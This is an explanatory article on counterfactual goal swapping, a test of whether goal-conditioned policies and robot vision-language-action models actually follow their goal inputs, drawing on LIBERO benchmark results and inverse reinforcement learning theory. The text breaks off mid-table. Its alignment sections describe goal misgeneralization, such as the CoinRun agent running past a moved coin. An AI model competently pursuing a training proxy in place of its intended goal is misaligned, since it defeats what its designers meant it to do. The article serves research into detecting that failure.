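# Counterfactual goal swapping as a test of goal-conditioned policies

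## Goal inputs and the swap test

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act from reward or from recorded behaviour, a policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action. An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in the current state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal input g, which states what the agent should achieve. Changing g should change what the agent does, and counterfactual goal swapping tests whether it does. A tester returns the agent to the same starting position, gives it a different goal that it could also achieve from there, and observes which of the two goals it pursues.

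The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the name "universal policy", and gives the simplest reward for training one: 1 if the agent reaches the goal state, 0 otherwise. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, writes the full objective as the expected value of Σ γ^t δ_g(s_t), which the policy should maximise for every goal g. Here δ_g(s_t) indicates whether the agent is at the goal at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes arriving earlier worth more. A policy that ignored g could not do well on many different goals from one starting state, but it can do perfectly well if training pairs each starting state with only one goal, which is common in robotics.

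### The forms a goal can take

The simplest goal is a coordinate, such as the x–y position that an agent should reach in a maze. Park and colleagues use a full state of the environment, so the goal for a legged robot describes its posture as well as its position. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) point out in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that any state can serve as a complete description of a task, so nobody has to write a reward function by hand.

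A goal can also be an image. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) defines a goal image as a picture of how the scene should look after the robot has finished. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a single robot policy different goal images and found that it changed its behavior to match them without retraining.

The goal can also be a number. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model that takes a desired return (the total reward it should collect) along with past states and actions, and outputs actions meant to achieve that return. To swap the goal in a video game, a tester would change the desired return from 500 points to 50.

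Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are given goals in ordinary language. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a VLA as a vision-language model trained on web data that developers then fine-tune to output robot actions. The name dates from RT-2, which expressed robot actions as text tokens. At each step, a typical VLA takes in camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction, which is the goal input, and returns a short chunk of future actions.

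A few models come up often: OpenVLA and its faster variant OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. World-action models are closely related, and learn to predict future camera frames as well as actions. A model can also take more than one form of goal. Kadam and Parsa note that the newer π0.7 accepts subgoal images alongside its instruction.

### Why success does not show that the goal was used

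Suppose a robot is trained at a kitchen table with a bowl, a mug and an empty plate on it, and every demonstration comes with the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". The trained robot now does this 98 times out of 100. We can't tell from this score whether it used the instruction, because a robot that had only learned to put the bowl on the plate whenever it was at this table would also get 98.

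Suppose the training data pairs each scene s with exactly one goal, so that g = f(s) for some function f. We can then turn any goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) into a goal-blind policy, π̃(a | s) = π(a | s, f(s)), which has no goal input. The two policies assign the same action probabilities on every training example, so they have the same training loss. They also have the same success rate on any benchmark that keeps the pairing. Neither the loss nor such a benchmark therefore gives any reason to prefer the goal-conditioned policy.

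Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, express the same point in Bayesian terms as P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o), where o is the observation, l the instruction and a the action. The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well it fits the instruction. A table like this one allows many tasks, but demonstrators usually record only a few of them, so the first factor nearly determines the action and the second has little effect. Fang and colleagues call the resulting reliance on the scene a vision shortcut. *Language2Drive* (2026) raises the same concern about self-driving. If each road scene comes with one expert trajectory and a sentence describing it, a model can learn to reproduce the trajectory without interpreting the sentence. The paper offers this as a plausible explanation for poor instruction following,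 and calls for controlled training comparisons to determine how much of the problem it explains.

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which researchers run most of these tests, has the problem in three of its four suites. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it for a different purpose, to study how robots carry knowledge over from one task to the next. It has 130 tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations for each. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

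- **LIBERO-Spatial**: the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and the instruction identifies one by where it stands.
- **LIBERO-Object**: each task asks for a different object, such as the ketchup or the milk, which the robot must place in a basket.
- **LIBERO-Goal**: all ten tasks share one scene, with the same objects in the same places, and only the goal differs.
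- **LIBERO-Long**: the tasks have several stages and take longer.

Only LIBERO-Goal uses the same scene for all ten tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. In the other LIBERO suites, the layout can reveal the task. The tests don't vary the wording of the instructions either. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that developers fine-tune each released LIBERO policy on ten instruction strings and test it on exactly the same ten.

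Fang and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with and without the instruction. On LIBERO-Object, it succeeded on 98.4% of runs with an instruction and 98.2% without one. On LIBERO-Goal, removing the instruction cut its success rate from 97.9% to 10.0%, about what a robot would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. A reader couldn't tell from the two normal scores alone that the policy needs the instruction to do well on LIBERO-Goal but not on LIBERO-Object.

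### The swap, step by step

In the kitchen table example, let the original goal g be "put the bowl on the plate" and the new goal g′ be "put the mug on the plate". The procedure below follows *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), with a few additions from other work. I chose that paper's version because it is unusually clean.

1. Choose a g′ that the robot could achieve from the same start. The mug has to be visible and within reach. Jiang and colleagues also kept the type of movement and the destination the same, so that only the target object changed. A pair of goals that one outcome would satisfy is useless.
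2. Freeze the policy's weights and fix everything except the goal: the position of every object, the robot's pose, the time limit, the simulator's random seed, and the policy's own seed if it samples its actions.
3. Run the policy with g and record the whole run.
4. Put everything back, replace g with g′, and run it again.
5. Score both runs against both goals.
6. Repeat from many starting positions, and run the original goal twice from each.

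The fifth step yields four numbers, where an ordinary benchmark reports only the first.

| Goal input | Bowl ends up on the plate | Mug ends up on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| "bowl" (g) | ordinary success | error: the wrong object |
| "mug" (g′) | persistence with the original goal | success at the new goal |

If the two rows differ by more than chance, the policy is sensitive to its goal input. To be obedient, its behaviour must also move towards the new goal. A robot that freezes whenever the instruction contains the word "mug" is sensitive but not obedient. Low figures in both cells of the second row are harder to interpret, since the robot may have tried to pick up the mug and dropped it.

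The sixth step matters because identical runs do not always have the same outcome. Li and colleagues ran one OpenVLA-OFT configuration twice from the same 500 starting states, and the outcomes differed in 4% of episodes, which they trace to low-precision arithmetic on a busy processor. A tester who ran each goal only once would have attributed those differences to the swap. Li and colleagues calculate that the smallest change 500 paired episodes can detect is 2.6 percentage points. Physical robots vary more between runs because there is no seed to fix and someone has to put the mug back by hand.

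Swap test scores can also be misread. Jiang and colleagues count committed attempts at an object separately from completed tasks. Fang and colleagues similarly record both whether the gripper touches the object and whether the robot completes the task. They score each run as "faithful" to the new instruction and as "biased" towards the training task. The faithful and biased contact rates can add up to more than 100%, because a robot can touch the mug and then the bowl in the same run.

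Checking only the final arrangement can also mislead. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) reports that a requested spatial relation sometimes came true because the robot had moved the wrong object, and was sometimes undone as the robot kept moving. For instance, if the request is to put the mug to the left of the bowl, a robot that always moves the bowl can satisfy it by pushing the bowl to the right. This matters for LIBERO, which defines each goal as a formula about the scene, such as "the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it", and ends the episode when the formula holds. A tester needs to check two formulas on every run and should log which object the gripper picked up.

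How much generalization a swap requires depends on what the policy saw in training. If demonstrators moved both the bowl and the mug at this table, the swap is familiar. If the policy learned to move mugs only at other tables, the swap is recombined, because every part of the goal appears in training but never as the goal for this scene. If the new goal is a teapot and the training data contains no teapots, the swap is novel.

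### Paraphrases, deletions and nonsense

Researchers edit instructions in several other ways, and the results don't all measure the same thing, though people often discuss them as if they did. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) usefully distinguishes nuisance changes, which leave the correct action unchanged, from counterfactual changes, which require a different one.

A paraphrase is a nuisance change. "Set the bowl down on the plate" asks for the same outcome as before, so the policy should do the same thing, and a goal-blind policy passes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that the policies it tested seemed robust to changes in wording, and added a goal-replacement test to find out whether that robustness came from understanding. The robots kept doing the original tasks, which showed that it did not. A policy can also depend on the instruction and still fail when it is reworded.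 Li and colleagues found that a single rewording cut OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%, although their other tests showed that nearly all of its success depended on the instruction.

The line between a paraphrase and a swap is also not always clear. One of Li's co-authors read the 240 paraphrases in the evaluation and found that 78 seemed to change the task, even though a language model had approved them all as equivalent.

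Deleting the goal shows what a policy does by default in a scene, although no action can then be scored as correct. This makes deletion a useful addition to a swap test. If a robot moves the bowl when the instruction is empty and also when asked for the mug, it is probably following its default rather than the instruction.

Nonsense goals vary in how much of the original instruction they replace. Jiang and colleagues replaced the objects in an instruction with random nouns (something like "put the volcano on the umbrella"), and in another condition replaced the entire instruction with an unrelated sentence. The robot cannot carry out either request, so only the original task can be scored. A drop in that score shows that the policy is sensitive to the instruction, but not that it follows instructions. In their experiments, random sentences made the policies worse at LIBERO tasks, yet when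 the instruction named another object that was present, the same policies mostly still took the original one. By contrast, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports policies whose outputs stayed the same even when the instruction was a jumble of meaningless tokens.

Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared five edits to the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models reacted little when the instruction was rephrased abstractly or named an absent object, and strongly when it was empty or gave a different direction. Changing the direction is the closest of these edits to a goal swap, provided the scene allows the robot to go the other way.

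A valid swap can also miss a failure. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes policies that attach a memorised movement to each instruction and pay too little attention to where objects are. Such a policy could pass a swap on LIBERO-Goal, where the objects always start in the same places, but reach for the mug's old position once the mug has been moved. Moving the objects while keeping the instruction the same would reveal this failure.

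### The interest for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend, and some proposals would do this by editing a system's goal directly. The best known is Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, known by its slogan, "Just Retarget the Search". Wentworth assumes that a capable trained system has internal concepts that match human ones, and that it plans using a general search process that can take different targets. With good enough tools for reading the network's internals, researchers would find the concept for the intended aim, find the search process, and point the search at that concept. The proposal works only if the edited goal then governs what the system does.

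Wentworth's proposal concerns a target inside the network, which a sentence or image given as input only approximates. A failed swap therefore does not refute the proposal, and even if the swap works, the policy may not contain a search process to retarget. Still, the goal input should be easier to use for redirecting the agent, because designers added it for that purpose and trained the agent to use it. If changing it fails to redirect the agent, there is less reason to expect success with a target that someone has to locate among the network's activations.

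The discussion under Wentworth's post is about a related doubt, whether skill at one goal carries over to another. One commenter notes that the chess engine Stockfish could in principle search for ways to keep as many pawns as possible, but its evaluation rules and endgame tables are built for winning and would not help with that goal. Wentworth, answering a similar objection, argues that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps to find a route through a maze whatever the two endpoints are. Swapping goals in a fixed environment can provide evidence about this disagreement, at least for agents small enough to test today.

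## What a passed or failed swap can prove

In a swap test, the tester chooses the goal separately from the scene, which breaks their usual pairing. If the robot's behavior then changes by more than it does between two identical runs, the goal input caused the difference.

### The swap as an intervention

Causal inference distinguishes between observing a variable's value and setting it, written as do(g = g′). *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that setting a variable counts as a do-operation when the chosen value does not depend on whatever normally determines that variable. In robot data the scene normally determines the goal, so a tester meets this condition by running both goals from every start. A tester who asked a language-model agent to reword its own goal would violate this condition, because the same model would produce both the change and the response.

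For a goal-conditioned policy, the result of the intervention is the policy evaluated at the new goal: P(a | s, do(g = g′)) = π(a | s, g′). The policy is sensitive to the goal if π(a | s, g) ≠ π(a | s, g′) for at least one scene and one pair of goals. A single reliable difference proves sensitivity, because a goal-blind policy has the same action distribution for every goal. Finding no difference in one swap doesn't prove that the policy is goal-blind, because the robot may treat "bowl" and "mug" alike and still respond to "left" and "right".

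Obedience requires a comparison of outcomes:

P(mug on plate | do("mug")) − P(mug on plate | do("bowl"))

If a robot puts the mug on the plate in 30% of runs when asked for the plate and 1% when asked for the bowl, swapping the goal from bowl to plate raises the rate of that outcome by 29 percentage points. The 30% success rate would be little evidence that the robot follows the goal if it also put the mug on the plate in 30% of runs when asked for the bowl.

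Even a large difference in behaviour after a swap does not show how the policy produced it. A lookup table with one memorised movement per instruction would change its movement when the instruction changes, and in an unchanged scene it would also carry out the new instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs that behave much like this.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A goal swap changes the goal but not the effects of actions, so it can't test for this kind of adaptation.

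### When a goal counts as familiar

How much a pass proves also depends on which goals the training data paired with each scene. Here is an invented training set for three rooms, each with a bowl, a mug and a plate on the table.

| Scene | Demonstrations of "bowl on plate" | Demonstrations of "mug on plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 50 | 0 |
| Office | 0 | 50 |
| Workshop | 25 | 25 |

The mug is the goal in half of the 150 training demonstrations, but in none of those recorded in the kitchen. A policy that ignored instructions could fit the kitchen and office data perfectly by recognising the room, and would make errors only on the workshop data.

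Let p(s, g) be the share of training examples that pair scene s with goal g. Since a robot never sees exactly the same image twice, s has to stand for a kind of scene. For a scene that occurs in training, this gives exact conditions for the three kinds of swap:

- **Familiar**: p(s, g′) > 0, as with the mug in the workshop.
- **Recombined**: p(s, g′) = 0, but every part of g′ occurs in some training goal, as with the mug in the kitchen.
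- **Novel**: some part of g′ occurs in no training goal at all, such as a teapot or a distance beyond the training range.

Saying that the goal g′ appeared in training means that its total probability, Σ_s p(s, g′), is positive. This is true for both the workshop and the kitchen swap, so only the joint distribution p(s, g′) distinguishes them. If the new goal involves a novel object, such as the teapot, the tester has to put it on the table. It should also be there for the run with the original goal, so that only the goal differs between the runs.

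Fang and colleagues distinguish familiar from recombined goals in a similar way. They divide the tasks a robot could do in a scene into those that demonstrators recorded there for fine-tuning and those that they rarely or never recorded there. They add that a task from the second group may still occur in the model's large pretraining dataset. A swapped goal can therefore be recombined relative to the fine-tuning data but familiar from pretraining, and a tester who can't inspect the pretraining data can't rule that out.

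The same problem arises without language or cameras. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five states and two actions. Some recorded trajectories lead from state 2 to state 3, and others from state 3 to state 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. A policy learns by imitating these trajectories, and each training goal is a state that occurs later in the same trajectory. The policy therefore never trains on going from state 2 to state 4, although it has seen both states many times. Even infinite data from the same sources doesn't help.

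The usual guarantees of supervised learning cover only new samples from the training distribution, where this pair has probability zero. Methods based on dynamic programming can still find the route, because they pass value backwards from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. Ghugare and colleagues also checked D4RL, a widely used collection of datasets that people believed to test for this skill, and found that its supposedly unseen state-goal pairs do appear in the data, so a label such as "unseen" is worth checking against the joint distribution of states and goals.

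Familiarity is also a matter of degree. Suppose the kitchen had 99 demonstrations with the bowl and one with the mug. The mug swap would then be familiar by the definition above, but training would do little to make the policy use the instruction, because using it would barely lower the loss. *APT* (2026) shows that the best vision-only policy has a training loss at most H(ℓ | v) above that of the best policy with both inputs, where v is the image and ℓ is the instruction. H(ℓ | v) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the instruction remains given the image. It is about 0.056 nats (the unit of the usual training loss) for the 99-to-1 kitchen, compared with 0.69 nats for the evenly divided workshop.

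*LangForce* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from the same inequality that, when H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, the model cannot learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already supplies. Equal training loss gives no reason to prefer a policy that uses the instruction, but it doesn't exclude one. Pretraining or chance could still produce such a policy, and a swap would reveal it.

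### Three causes of failure

If the robot does not put the mug on the plate when asked, it may not be reading the goal, meaning that the instruction has no effect on its actions. It may read the goal but not understand it, for instance because it does not connect the word "mug" with the object on the table. Or it may understand the goal but lack the skill to achieve it, for instance because its gripper keeps slipping off the handle. Competence at a goal requires both understanding and skill, so a success rate of zero does not show which of these three causes is responsible.

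| Cause | Likely behaviour when asked for the mug | Behaviour with other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Does not read the goal | Moves the bowl, as before | The same for every goal |
| Does not understand the goal | Moves the bowl, takes a wrong object, or does nothing useful | Obeys the goals it understands |
| Lacks the skill | Reaches for the mug and fails | Obeys where the movements are easier |

The causes can also combine. A policy might use only the verb of each instruction, so that it puts something on the plate but picks its usual object. It then responds to some swaps but not others. Results in the middle row are hard to interpret because a robot given a goal it cannot interpret falls back on its default behaviour, which is often the original task.

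### The most a goal-blind policy can score

A tester can sometimes rule out goal-blindness from success rates alone. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) built a benchmark with several feasible tasks for each LIBERO layout. They note that when k tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time.

Suppose a single run can achieve at most one of the goals g₁, …, g_k, and let q_i be the probability that a run achieves g_i. For a goal-blind policy, q_i is the same whichever goal the tester enters. Since a run achieves at most one goal, q₁ + … + q_k ≤ 1. If the tester asks for each goal equally often, the average success rate is (q₁ + … + q_k)/k, which is at most 1/k. Acting at random does not raise this limit, since it only spreads the same total probability over more goals.

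For LIBERO-Goal, the bound is 10%. When Fang and colleagues removed the instruction, which makes any policy goal-blind, π0.5 scored 10.2% there and π0 scored 3.4%. π0.5 could have slightly exceeded the bound by chance, since the bound applies to the expected score, or because the goals may not fully exclude one another. If a robot has time to put the bowl on the plate and then open a drawer, one run can satisfy two goals. If a run can satisfy up to m of the k goals, the bound becomes m/k. A tester can keep m at 1 by counting only the first goal that the robot completes.

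With few goals, the bound is weak. A robot that always moves the bowl, and succeeds 98% of the time, averages 49% over "bowl" and "mug", so an average of 49% doesn't show that a policy uses the instruction. Leaving the original goal out of the average makes the test stronger. If the policy achieves the original goal with probability q₀ whatever the instruction, its average over the other k − 1 goals is at most (1 − q₀)/(k − 1). With ten goals and q₀ = 0.9, that is 1.1%, so even modest success at the new goals would rule out goal-blindness.

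A score above the bound shows that the policy uses its goal input, but a score below it doesn't show that the policy ignores that input. A policy that uses the input but drops everything it picks up could also score below the bound.

### What a failed run tells us

To choose between those explanations, the tester needs to record what the robot did when it failed. The percentages below are invented and describe two policies. One is goal-blind, and the other is obedient but unskilled, so it usually tries for the new goal and fails.

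| Outcome after the swap | Goal-blind | Obedient but unskilled | Which policy the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves the new goal | 2% | 10% | Unskilled, 5 to 1 |
| Reaches for the new goal and fails | 3% | 70% | Unskilled, about 23 to 1 |
| Repeats the original goal | 90% | 10% | Goal-blind, 9 to 1 |
| Does something else | 5% | 10% | Unskilled, 2 to 1 |

If the tester records only that the robot failed, the result barely helps distinguish a goal-blind policy from an unskilled one. The goal-blind policy fails in 98% of runs and the unskilled one in 90%, so a failure favours goal-blindness by 98 to 90, or about 1.09 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would raise their probability of goal-blindness to 52%. If the tester records that the robot repeated the original goal, the ratio is 90 to 10, and the same person would raise it to 90%. About 26 failures recorded without that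 detail, treated as independent, would provide as much evidence as one repetition.

The ratio of 9 to 1, however, assumes that the unskilled policy understands the request. Suppose there is a probability u that it does not understand this particular goal, in which case it falls back on its habit and behaves exactly like the goal-blind policy. Its overall probability of repeating the original goal is then 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u). For u = 0.5 this is 50%, and the ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. For u = 1 the ratio is 1, and repetition does not help distinguish the two policies.

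Running the same swap again hardly helps. A policy that does not know the word "teapot" will not know it on the next run either. After n repetitions in n runs, the ratio is

0.9ⁿ / (u · 0.9ⁿ + (1 − u) · 0.1ⁿ),

which never exceeds 1/u. With u = 0.5, a thousand repetitions favour goal-blindness by no more than 2 to 1. The tester has to change the goal to make progress, because a policy that falls back on habit should still obey goals it understands, and a goal-blind policy obeys none. For the same reason, persistence after a familiar swap is much stronger evidence of goal-blindness than persistence after a novel one.

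### Capability failures and goal failures

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) draws a related distinction between an agent that breaks in a new situation and one that competently does something its designers did not intend. Robustness then has two axes, capability and alignment, and more of it is not always better, because we might prefer a confused system to one that pursues the wrong objective well. Mikulik conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure, but in a swap test the tester can tell the two failures apart in clear cases. If a robot is asked for the mug but neatly places the bowl on the plate, it has kept its capability but missed the goal. If it drops the mug, it has pursued the right goal but failed to carry it out.

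*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the distinction in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They counted this as goal misgeneralization, and dying or getting stuck as a capability failure.

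Their baseline serves the same purpose as the 1/k bound. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so they calculated how often such an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin must have influenced them to some extent. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, so breaking a pairing in a small share of training levels can be enough to change what an agent learns.

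The CoinRun experiment reverses the setup of a goal swap. The experimenters changed the environment and kept the intended goal the same, and the agent has no goal input. In both tests, the worrying result is an agent that competently pursues whatever worked in training. A policy that keeps pursuing the original goal after a swap corresponds to the CoinRun agent running past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of a run. An "agent" optimises some reward function, and a "device" follows a policy without optimising anything. They diagnose goal misgeneralization when the system earns little of the intended reward but its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of agents than under a mixture of devices. Like the likelihood comparison above, this one is sensitive to the choice of alternatives. In an unchanged kitchen, a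 device that replays one stored movement looks much like an agent whose goal is to have the bowl on the plate.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Their running example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected negative reward, though it still navigated the obstacles well. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a failure of capability.

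The extra requirement affects how we classify a failed swap. If the robot places the bowl perfectly but could not have lifted the mug, the failure may be goal misgeneralization under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but it is a capability failure under the stricter definition.

Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if developers can tune it to do the task well much faster than they could train it from scratch. In Hou and Zhao's study, π0.5's success rate on one new task rose from 3.75% to 90% after fine-tuning on 56 demonstrations of it. The arm could evidently make the movement, so hardware did not cause the earlier failures. But the study lacks the comparison with a model trained from scratch that this definition requires, and the demonstrations could have taught the missing skill as well as the meaning of the instruction.

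Greater capability can make a goal failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a hypothetical planner with one learned model that predicts the effects of actions and another that scores the outcomes. If the scoring model is biased, better predictions make the planner better at reaching the wrong outcome. Likewise, a goal-blind robot with a steadier gripper would persist with the bowl more reliably.

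Testers need to distinguish three causes of a failed swap: a capability failure, a goal failure, and a failure to understand the goal. The third is hard to classify because it resembles the other two. Understanding an instruction is a capability, so lacking it looks like a capability failure. But a robot that doesn't understand the new goal may carry out the original task with great skill, which looks like a goal failure.

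### Why behaviour does not determine a goal

A commenter on Mikulik's post suggested measuring capability separately by inferring a reward function from the agent's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting how many steps it takes to match the original. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the first step, called inverse reinforcement learning, cannot succeed on behaviour alone.

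Suppose an agent has a reward function R, which captures what it is trying to achieve, and a planner p, which converts a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly wants to recover p and R from p(R) = π. But every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives satisfies p(R) = π for any R.

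That planner is obviously a cheat, and one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work, using three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
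- the greedy pair with both signs reversed, so that the planner minimises a reward that penalises doing what π does.

Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair yields π, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair. Each degenerate pair needs only a few more instructions than π. The three degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest explanation, provided the programming language is reasonable.

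A sensible pair can be reversed in the same way. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), and the two pairs are about equally simple. So the observer can't tell an agent that competently pursues R from one that incompetently pursues its opposite.

The paper's further claim, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. The argument is that a reasonable pair must specify which human choices are biased and by how much. This makes the pair complicated, but it could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. If the conjecture were false, a preference for simplicity might rule out the degenerate pairs, but the sign-reversed pair would remain.

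Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring an agent's aims. People often agree when they judge each other's aims, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions" about what agents want and how well they plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) try to state such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assume that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, since an agent with the opposite rewards that consistently works against them would fit the behavior equally well. They then also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward function on some of the tasks. With known rewards, the observer can learn the planner first and use it to infer the remaining rewards.

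In tests on simulated agents, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but this gain was smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network that imitated one.

Experiments can also help, given some assumption about the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier work in which combining several environments narrowed down the possible rewards of an agent that follows a particular model of noisy optimality. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), full identification would require an observer who sees everything and can design new environments, and an agent that maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to each of them. No robot in a swap test comes close to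 meeting the two conditions on the agent.

### When the tester supplies the goal

A swap test avoids the problem for some conclusions, because the tester typed the goal and doesn't have to infer it. Sensitivity and obedience describe how behaviour changes with g, and the tester can measure both without splitting the policy into a planner and a reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that any score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Even if that is right, it is still a fact that the robot moved the mug when asked for the mug and the bowl when asked for the bowl.

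The theorem matters again when the tester asks why a swap failed, because knowing the goal input is different from knowing the goal the policy pursues. Suppose the policy converts the input g into an internal target h(g), and its planner converts that target into behaviour p(h(g)). The robot was asked for the mug and moved the bowl. Perhaps h turned "mug" into the target "bowl on plate", which the planner then achieved. Or perhaps h produced the correct target, and the planner has a strange defect that turns mug targets into bowl movements. Both explanations fit the run. Nearly everyone would choose the first, but that choice relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

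Successful swaps rule out some of the degenerate explanations. A planner that ignores its target can't produce different behaviour for different goals, so one reliable difference excludes it, assuming the planner stays the same when the goal changes. Swaps can't exclude the greedy explanation, because for each goal one can define a reward for doing whatever the policy does. The lookup table of memorised movements is a similar explanation, but a tester can check it by moving the mug and seeing whether the robot reaches for the old position. No experiment can refute the greedy explanation, because the theorem's reward function already covers every state the robot could be in.

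In practice, testers rely on assumptions much like those in the 2019 paper by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues. They assume that a robot that lifts mugs in the office will have similar skill with mugs in the kitchen, and that a robot that reaches for the mug and drops it was trying to move it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot arm, but they become less secure as the new goal moves further from the training data. Other researchers measure goal-directedness relative to an agent's abilities, which they must estimate separately.

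If a tester assumes that an agent is competent, swapping its goals can reveal how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can determine the third. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and an environment. The paper proves that the environment can be derived from the policy by varying the goal. Its algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible sequences of subgoals and observes which one it starts on. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to complete, so its choices over many such pairs reveal the probabilities with which actions change the environment.

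Let P be one of these probabilities. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error in the estimate of P is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51. The bound is not useful for n = 1, and the researchers prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about the environment's dynamics. A lookup table that passes ten swaps on LIBERO-Goal is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, because it is competent only at ten goals, not at long combinations of them.

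Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the competence condition, in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the algorithm recovered the dynamics with a low average error because the agents did well at most long goals. We cannot assume the same of a policy that has just failed a swap. If it chooses the bowl over the mug, that could mean that the bowl is easier to move, or only that the policy does not connect the word "mug" with the object.

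## Swaps between goals the policy was trained on

The standard LIBERO-Goal evaluation is already a swap test with familiar goals, because its ten tasks share one scene. By the 1/k bound, a policy that ignores the goal can score at most 10% on it. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.9%, and Fang and colleagues measured 98.0% for π0.5.

That bound assumes that a run achieves only one goal, but dropping the assumption makes little difference here. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports runs of about 108 steps on this suite, with a limit of 300. A robot that ignored its instruction and did as many tasks as it could would finish two or three, for an average of 20% or 30%. The high average also leaves little room for a weak task. Even if OpenVLA-OFT achieved nine of the ten goals every time, it would have to achieve the tenth 79% of the time to average 97.9%. Both policies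 therefore obey the instruction for all ten goals.

Grant and colleagues also ran a direct swap on π0.5 in LIBERO-Goal. Given the correct instruction, it completed the task in 91.5% of 236 runs. Given another task's instruction, it completed the original task in none of 236 runs. They don't report a separate score for the new goal, but giving another task's instruction in this scene amounts to running that task's ordinary test. π0.5 succeeded on those tests about 92% of the time, so it shows no persistence on LIBERO-Goal and does nearly as well at the new goal as at the original one.

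### Deleting the goal

If the policy relies on the instruction to select the task, removing the instruction should lower the score to the bound or below. The table gives success rates in percent with an empty instruction. The first number in each cell comes from Fang and colleagues and the second from Grant and colleagues. A dash means there is no usable result. With normal instructions, these models scored between 83% and 100% on the same suites.

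| Model | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10.0 / 12.0 | 98.2 / 96.0 | 83.2 / 58.0 | 85.0 / – |
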